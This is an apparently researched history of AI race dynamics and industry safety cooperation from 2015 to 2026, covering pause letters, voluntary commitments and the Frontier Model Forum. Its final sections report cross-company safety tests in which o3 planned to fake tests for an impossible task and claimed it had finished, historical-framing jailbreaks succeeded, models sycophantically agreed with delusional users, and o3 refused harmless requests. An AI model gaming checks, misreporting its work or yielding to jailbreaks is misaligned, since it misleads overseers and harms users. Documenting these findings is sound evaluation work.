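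The notes also quote Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the 2019 cooperation paper with Askell. He wrote that AI was already in an arms race, by which he meant market competition as well as military rivalry. But he doubted that Bostrom's simple model fitted this race, because many researchers seemed to care about safety. He also thought customers might reward ethical companies, so the better firms might invest a lot in safety out of self-interest.

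### The argument over openness

Six days after OpenAI announced its founding, Alexander (2015) published *Should AI Be Open?*, a post that Sutskever later summarised for the other founders. In it, Alexander imagined a race between a careful Dr. Good and a careless Dr. Amoral, who would skip years of testing and so win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but he thought open publication would remove that advantage.

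Alexander had also talked to people in the field and got the impression that competition was heating up faster than anyone had expected. He had hoped everyone involved would be "good cooperators", but concluded, "I guess I was wrong." His account was more a second-hand report about 2015 than a forecast, and he acknowledged that OpenAI's founders might know something he didn't.

Sam Altman was more hopeful in an interview that Alexander quotes. He thought a world in which many AIs stop the occasional bad actor was far more likely than one with a single, vastly more powerful AI. He also predicted that anything his own organisation developed would be available to everyone.

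Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, a careless person who downloaded the plans could not do much with them. This need would also limit the race to a few rich organisations, which could make agreement easier.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worked out the effects of openness in more detail. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race becomes closer. Suppose making an AI safe takes six more months once the rest of it works. A developer with a year's lead can take those six months and still be ahead, but a developer that takes them in a close race may lose the lead to someone less careful.

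Bostrom expected a large enough group of competitors to include at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten.

These claims are conditional, and Bostrom did not say how close the race would be. He also called his conclusions tentative. He made one forecast about cooperation without such a condition, which was that safety research was likely to be relatively open. He favoured openness about safety methods, and saw less reason to worry about publishing other research while advanced AI was far off. A project could start open and become closed later, as Sutskever had proposed privately in 2016, so its early openness would not guarantee that it would share advanced AI.

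Some less famous authors worried more about the number of rivals. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible close competitor. It adds that publishing results would help create more competitors, some perhaps less committed to safety. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, warned that a race could develop whatever the developers' motives, including a wish to help humanity quickly.

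### Doubts about the race model

The evidence that a close race must be dangerous was weaker than many warnings implied. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda mostly about states, describes the idea that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small as "plausible and important", but treats its robustness as an open question. It cites an economic model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Dafoe was more confident that large returns to being first would pressure competitors to be less cautious than they should be.

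Dafoe called a race only "plausible". He cited Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2018 that talking about AI as a race carried its own risks. A company that constantly hears that its rivals are racing has a reason to hurry even if they aren't.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that developing AI faster had to make it less safe. Much of the earlier work pictured advanced AI as a single self-improving agent. Drexler instead expected many AI services, each doing a particular task, including the tasks that make up AI research. People could guide and monitor that research from outside its fastest loop without having to slow it down. He also thought competition gave developers little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, although it might favour systems that tell people what they want to hear.

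Drexler's claim was about what developers could do. Even if a company cut its monitoring to save money, he would still be right that it didn't need to.

The disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists therefore depended partly on how much safety would add to development costs. Dafoe listed views that ranged from an extra 10 percent to an extra 1,000 percent. If the increase were entirely in time, a one-year project would take about 13 months at the low figure and 11 years at the high one. A careful company in a competitive market might survive the first delay, but not the second. One view on his slides was that safety would not be hard if developers had two years to work on it once the system existed, but would be almost impossible if they didn't.

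### Reasons to expect either outcome

The people who ran the leading laboratories knew these arguments and often knew each other. Bostrom thanks DeepMind's three founders and Paul Christiano for help with his openness paper. The few organisations involved shared a research culture in which people expected to publish. Bostrom thought self-interest also supported this culture, because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a laboratory that wants to hire the best of them has to allow it.

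The same habits made it hard to keep a lead. Published results help competitors, and Bostrom noted that staff and interns take ideas to new employers. In January 2021, for example, Jan Leike, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI. Such a move can strengthen ties between two safety teams, but it also shows both companies that their rival may soon learn what they know.

The need for money gave developers a clearer reason to race. Dafoe cites a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who found that the computing used to train the leading AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months, or growing almost elevenfold each year. Their analysis made no prediction about rivals' conduct. But a laboratory that wanted to stay among the leaders while computing use grew this fast would soon need more than donations, and investors who put in large sums would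 want a return.

Dafoe's conditions for international cooperation in AI are also useful for assessing companies. Most of them match the five factors that Askell and colleagues listed a year later, but Dafoe also wanted the parties to agree on what compliance means and to be able to verify it quickly and publicly. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on both of these conditions, and on how much a party loses if another defects and how much it gains by defecting itself. Companies had some shared interest in cooperating in 2018, since Hassabis and OpenAI had both described a race as a danger. Trust was patchier, given what OpenAI's founders wrote privately about DeepMind. The companies still had no agreed safety standards, and outsiders could not see how they tested their models.

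### OpenAI starts to sell its models

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, it also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI wrote at the time that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred commercial partner.

Less than a year later, in June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text on almost any subject, and it began charging for the service that autumn. Customers sent text to the model over the internet and received its replies, while OpenAI kept the model itself. OpenAI said, reasonably, that the income would help pay for its research and that it could stop misuse more easily this way than if anyone could download the model. The service also gave OpenAI customers it could lose to a rival,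 which it did not have when it wrote the Charter.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. OpenAI presented the money as a means to its mission. The journalist Karen Hao, who had interviewed many of its staff and others in the field, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020 that fierce competitiveness and the pressure to raise funds had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Her article appeared before the paid service existed, so her reading did not depend on hindsight. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, and Musk, who had left OpenAI by then and was hardly neutral, complained that Microsoft had essentially captured it.

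DeepMind also had commercial pressures. In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's founders had tried for years to win more independence from Google and had failed.

### The departures that became Anthropic

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in friendly terms on 29 December 2020. It said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship with them for years to come. Amodei told his colleagues that they shared the goal of safe AGI, and that everyone in the field had a duty to work together to make things go well. The announcement did not mention a disagreement about safety.

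Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. The largest backer was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Rosa and colleagues list among those involved in their work on avoiding a race. Anthropic said it was focusing on research for the time being but also intended to deploy its systems. Press coverage described it as a research organization. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have thought it was a safety lab that would not compete for customers.

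The reasons for the split became clearer later, though mostly through accounts from one side. In a 2024 interview, Amodei denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to build and sell GPT-3. He said the dispute was about how to build and sell such models, and whether he trusted the leadership to do so carefully. He preferred to start a company and show that his way worked, an approach that he and others came to call a "race to the top".

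The split is mixed evidence for the forecasts. The group that left included Amodei, Chris Olah and Tom Brown, who had all co-written safety papers with people at other laboratories, so personal ties between companies survived. But a shared concern about safety had not been enough to keep everyone in one organisation. It had led to another developer, which Armstrong and colleagues would usually count as an added danger.

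### Kokotajlo's forecast of August 2021

The most detailed forecast of these years came after these events. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined the history of AI year by year, starting in 2022. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wanted to replace abstract talk about the future with dates and numbers.

In Kokotajlo's story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models by 2022 that handle images as well as text. By 2023 venture capitalists are investing heavily in start-ups, and the largest models earn back their training costs within about a year. In 2024 companies stop training substantially bigger models, but only because they prefer to spend their money refining the ones they have. The companies do not slow down together at any point from 2022 to 2025, although Kokotajlo did not explicitly predict that they wouldn't.

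Kokotajlo knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible, but he fully expected events to quickly diverge from his own. Alexander, by then his co-author, later wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. The first exceptions, such as the date of American limits on chip exports, do not concern how companies treated each other.

### The forecasts as testable claims

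The table restates the main predictions specifically enough that they could be proved wrong. Most of the originals set no deadline, and some were about states or developers in general, so the restatements are narrower. Hassabis's warning is left out because it contains no usable prediction about companies.

| Who and when | Kind of statement | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage, by March 2015 | Flat claim about the present | AI developers were already competing in an arms race |
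| Reading-group member, March 2015 | Confident forecast | A developer that gains an advantage does not share it with competitors |
| Altman, December 2015 | Unhedged promise and forecast | Anything OpenAI develops is available to everyone |
| Alexander, December 2015 | Fear, based on private conversations | A developer that tests much more carefully than its rivals falls behind them |
| Bostrom, 2017 | Hedged forecast | Developers share safety research relatively openly, even if they keep other work secret |
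| Bostrom, 2017 | Tentative, conditional forecast | In a close race, a developer that pauses for safety loses its lead |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | Firm but conditional forecast | Where being first pays well, developers face pressure to take too little care |
| Drexler, 2019 | Claim about what is possible | A developer can keep people overseeing automated AI research without slowing it down |
| Altman, December 2020 | Hope | OpenAI and Anthropic's founders collaborate in the years after the split |
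| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Detailed forecast, with low confidence in the details | Several companies have rival giant models by 2022, and investors pour money into AI start-ups in 2023 |

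## 2022–2024: The commercial race and the first joint pledges

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that gained more than a million users in five days. Its rivals had similar technology but had been slower to release it. Google announced a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky for the public, according to the *New York Times* article *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, reprinted by Communications Today. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research.

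Meta released a chatbot three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Mark Riedl, a computing professor interviewed for the same article, thought OpenAI had gained an advantage by releasing its models and learning from users. He didn't think its technology was necessarily better than Google's or Meta's.

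### Google and Microsoft speed up

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Grant and Metz reported that Google had reassigned staff from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to develop and release AI products. In January 2023, Deccan Herald described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. Safety and accuracy were priorities for a chatbot version of Google's search engine. Google set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. It also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

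When Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, it wanted Google to respond. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and added, "And I want people to know that we made them dance" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
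| December 2022 | Google declares a code red |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft unveils the new Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to some users |
| 20 April | Google merges its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind |

Google's staff disagreed about whether Bard was ready. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which reprints a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one employee who tried Bard called it "a pathological liar" and another found that its scuba-diving advice could kill people. Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed new products, had told colleagues in December that a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent might be enough for a launch, though products still had to score 100 percent on child safety.

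In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to Communications Today's sources. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders made the final decision.

Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about problems they could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. That month Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its largest technology ethics teams, although it said hundreds of people at the company still worked on ethics.

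If the employees are right, Google cut corners by weakening its safety reviews to release sooner. Many spoke anonymously, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, but internal documents support parts of their account. Most of the risks they described were false answers, bias and bad advice, rather than the catastrophes in the race models. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out as co-leader of its AI ethics team, doubted that the company had ever been especially careful. She thought it had moved slowly because it had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT came out.

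Later in 2023 Nadella attributed his challenge to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). The events fit Scott Alexander's 2015 fear that a more careful developer would fall behind, but Google did not stay behind. In December 2025 Altman declared his own code red because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Schillace's belief that a few weeks could settle the contest was wrong in this case, but it influenced how companies behaved at the time.

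The merger of Google's laboratories also brought DeepMind further into the race. Demis Hassabis, who had warned in 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish", now led the combined group. Google said the merger would "significantly accelerate" its progress and help it build more capable systems more safely.

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organised the Asilomar conference, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose one if companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories could continue work on existing systems and would use the time to write shared safety rules,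 with independent experts checking that they followed them.

The signatories supported their case by quoting OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories wrote, "That point is now."

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March and more than 30,000 by September. They included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and three DeepMind researchers. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, and Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, also signed. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign.

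*Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (Hurst, 2023) concluded that the major AI developers had not paused. That is true of the industry as a whole, but the experts' letter covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and few companies could build such models in 2023.

| Developer | What it did from late March to late September 2023 | Did it train a model more powerful than GPT-4? |
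|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Added features to ChatGPT and sold a version to businesses | Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 |
| Google | Released PaLM 2 in May and announced that Gemini was in training | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 in July | Unknown; Claude 2 was not more powerful |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 in July for anyone to download | Unknown; Llama 2 was weaker |
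| Microsoft | Opened the new Bing to everyone in May | No public sign of it |
| xAI | Musk announced the company in July | Unknown; its first model came out in November and was weaker |
| Stability AI | Released small language models in April and an image model in July | No public sign of it |

Google's conduct conflicts most clearly with the letter. It was training Gemini during those six months, and when it released the model in December, it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

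OpenAI may have done what the signatories asked without agreeing to it. Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Nobody outside could check this. OpenAI also apparently had its own reasons to wait, so Downs and colleagues would not count this as deep cooperation. Altman also pointed out that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. But Microsoft's new Bing was already running on GPT-4 in February, so some members of the public had it about a month before the official release.

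Two of the signatories ran companies that continued to develop AI. Musk had registered xAI two weeks before the date on the letter, and in April he talked about building an AI called "TruthGPT". Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, released its first language models the same month. Neither company is known to have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause, so both may have kept to the letter's terms, although Musk had started a new competitor in what the signatories called "an out-of-control race".

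The letter only proposed a pause, so companies that ignored it broke no promise. In an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, a company could have helped bring about a pause by publicly offering to join one if its rivals did. None of the leading developers made such an offer.

The letter had more effect on politicians. A US Senate hearing cited it, and the European Parliament sent a formal reply, according to Hurst.

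### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, four months after the letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024, for a total of 16. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts;
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
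- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report faults;
- label AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The companies did not promise to slow down. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to a new model just below GPT-4's level. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

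The second commitment dealt most directly with cooperation between rivals. Companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. "Work toward" is vague, since a company could hold talks for years and still claim to be doing it. They also agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. That promise is specific enough to check, but the commitment describes the forum only as something that "can" help members share information about risks. It doesn't require a company to tell anyone if it discovers a dangerous ability in its own model. Within a week, four of the seven companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum.

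### What companies could show for it

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies yes or no on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports.

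OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. The average was 53 percent. Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, the lowest of the eight averages, but it rises to 23 percent in the study's fuller results, where Palantir receives full marks.

Information sharing also averaged 53 percent, but its four indicators gave very different results:

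| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shared non-public information with governments | 2 |

All 16 companies got the first point because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Without that point, the average for information sharing would be 37.5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared information with governments, having signed agreements letting the institute test their models.

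The companies judged their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers disagreed because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories for statements in December 2024. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon in *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* and cited the company's membership of industry bodies. Google's reply in the same collection of emails listed under information sharing its support for a public research programme, its help with a safety benchmark and its signature on the Seoul commitments. Neither company described warning a rival about a particular danger.

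### Why "no public evidence" differs from "not done"

Companies had promised to publish results under only one of the eight commitments. A company could fulfill the others privately, for example by warning a rival, and still score zero. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since describing how a company guards its model weights can help a thief. A company may also have no right to publish information about another company's model. The researchers admit that they may have missed documents that companies removed from their websites or made hard to find.

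The scores can be too generous as well. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of them got those points without making any models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. For example, Meta got a point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

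A 53 percent score therefore doesn't mean companies broke nearly half of their promises. All 16 kept the promise to join a forum, but the promise to "work toward" sharing information is too vague to judge. A high score also doesn't show that the White House changed a company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. The researchers suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, some of these companies had promised what they were already doing.

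### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The list overlapped with the White House list but also included xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which safeguards it would have in place before its models reached given levels of danger. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

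In the Seoul commitments, companies also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks. But each company set its own limits, and a company with vague limits might never have to stop.

| By the Paris summit | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
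| Published only a draft | xAI |
| Appear to have published none | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Here the companies had promised to publish a document, so its absence is much better evidence of a broken promise than it was for the White House commitments. Nine companies met the deadline. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the revised version it said would come within three months took about six. The other six companies appear to have broken the promise. Some of them, such as IBM and Samsung, were not competing to build the most powerful models, so their apparent failure to publish matters less than that of Mistral and Zhipu.

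The deadline probably changed what some companies did, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the ten days before the summit or on its opening day. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had less to do to meet it, since they already had frameworks.

### Did the pledges lead to law or delay it?

The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the White House said built on them, required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments.

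California provides better evidence that pledges can become law. In September 2025 it passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This is close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Legislators could point out that major developers already published such frameworks, which made it hard to call the requirement unworkable.

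The opposing argument is that pledges let companies look responsible while avoiding stricter rules. The compliance study warns that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the European Union rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general AI models. The final law included binding rules for these models.

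An earlier California bill, SB 1047, comes closer to being an example of displacement. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, which several of them had already promised to do in some form. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would also have required outside audits and made companies liable for severe harm, so their opposition does not prove that their pledges were insincere. SB 53, which passed a year later, contained neither provision.

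## 2023–2026: Shared safety findings and tests of rivals' models

Rival developers share safety findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In the joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders said they planned to advance safety research, develop technical tests and build a public library of solutions.

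### A small budget and a safety fund

The Frontier Model Forum had revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). A company can join if it shows that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Each of the six members has an employee on the board. Outsiders have no seats, whereas the founders of the Partnership on AI gave outsiders half the seats on its board. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member of the Forum.

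The Forum's founders and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with about $12 million to pay for outside research. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to test whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can use it.

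This work is useful and costs the members very little. In 2025, Alphabet alone earned as much as the whole fund about every 48 minutes.

### What the members agreed to tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce something it should refuse);
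- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and details of who might be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum had already helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

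The agreement is voluntary. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may tell the other members, but nothing in the Forum's description requires it to.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both harmless and harmful purposes in biology or cybersecurity. The update does not say how many warnings members exchanged, or whether any company changed a model or held back a release because of one.

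The founders gave the Forum the task of establishing secure ways to share information about risks among companies, governments and others with a stake. This was more definite than the White House commitment to "work toward" sharing. The Forum took 20 months to do this for its member companies. Its agreement did not cover anyone else, and in February 2026 it was still planning a trial with developers outside the Forum. Members do talk to the US government, but mostly through their own channels.

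Legal concerns probably caused part of the delay. Competitors that exchange private information risk breaking antitrust law, and the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections. Its director told a congressional subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allowed them to share, and on when information they volunteered to a government agency might become public (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) also calls for clearer protections, and suggests learning from cybersecurity, where the exchange of warnings is better established.

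### Joining forces against copying

The most specific public account of joint work through the Forum concerns distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers object when a competitor does it on a large scale in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all raised the problem publicly in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that by April they were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to distill their models. Sharing information presumably helps because a copier can spread its requests across several companies so that none of them notices anything unusual.

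There is a safety argument for this. Meserole points out that the student model acquires the teacher model's abilities but not its safeguards. If its developer then releases the student model openly, anyone can misuse it.

But the three companies would have had good reason to cooperate even if distilled models were safe, because copying erodes the lead that their sales depend on. None of them had to give up revenue or slow down, so Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation. The three are also market leaders cooperating against competitors, which may be why Meserole thought clearer legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

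### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's AI systems, and they published the results on 27 August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms. The joint evaluation still fulfilled the hope for collaboration that Altman had expressed when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

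OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It left out o3-pro because that model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools supported best. Both companies ran their own models through the same tests for comparison. Each also relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, so the results mostly reflect what the models had learned in training.

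Both Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can write out their thinking before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are not.

OpenAI (2025) reported these main results:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a secret contained in its hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Conflicting instructions | Obey those hidden instructions when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
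| Jailbreaks | Refuse 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
| Maths tutor | Help a student without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well; Opus 4 with reasoning did much worse than Sonnet 4 |
| Factual questions | Answer from memory, or admit to not knowing | Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
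| Scheming | Do a task under pressure without cheating or lying about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly |

The jailbreak scores are sensitive to grading errors. An automatic grader marked the answers, and the score depended on the most harmful tenth, or roughly 120 out of 1,200. If the grader wrongly marked 5 percent of all answers as harmful, those errors could make up half of the answers that counted. OpenAI's researchers read many of the supposed failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, the grader counted an answer as a failure even though Opus 4 had recommended lawful, objective criteria to a landlord who wanted to hide his prejudice against certain tenants.

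Some jailbreaks worked on both companies' models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to describe effective ways to promote racism, but answered when the question was about the past. Asking about the past also got o4-mini to explain how restaurant owners had fooled health inspectors, and it worked even more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Rivals have good reason to warn each other about jailbreaks, since one that works on one company's model may well work on another's.

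On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models made fewer errors because they answered fewer questions. If one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and another answers all 100, and each gets half of its answers right, the first makes 15 errors and the second makes 50. But the first also gives only 15 correct answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

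OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, because if Claude had mainly refused questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's, unless it was less accurate to begin with. All the models did far better when they could look things up, so the test is weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary use.

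OpenAI worked on the scheming tests with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They put each model in 13 situations, 100 times each. In one situation, the model had to write a program that sorted a million numbers in under a millisecond, which is impossible. In the reasoning OpenAI published, o3 planned to write its own tests so that the program would seem to pass, and then it claimed to have finished.

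### What Anthropic found

Anthropic concentrated on what models might try to do in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The users often had to repeat themselves or offer a flimsy excuse, such as doing research to prevent harm, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*. o3 was the hardest to misuse, but it refused too many harmless requests.

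Models from both companies showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed to have delusions, especially in longer conversations. In another test, the Claude models were more successful at subtle sabotage. Anthropic did not consider any of the models seriously misaligned overall.

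Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their results cannot be combined into a single ranking. Still, Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, and o3 also did better than Opus 4 with reasoning in OpenAI's scheming tests. Both companies also found problems with o4-mini. Because their methods differed, this agreement is less likely to be an accident of how one company wrote its tests. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing a result that made its most powerful model look worse than a competitor's.

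### What the exercise changed

OpenAI said the results mostly confirmed what it already knew. It was already working on misuse and sycophancy, and it said GPT-5, released three weeks before the results were published, had improved on both. It found some of Anthropic's less conventional tests useful, including those for whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because they covered situations outside its own priorities. Anthropic said it had learned about the limits of its own models from OpenAI's findings, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its tools.

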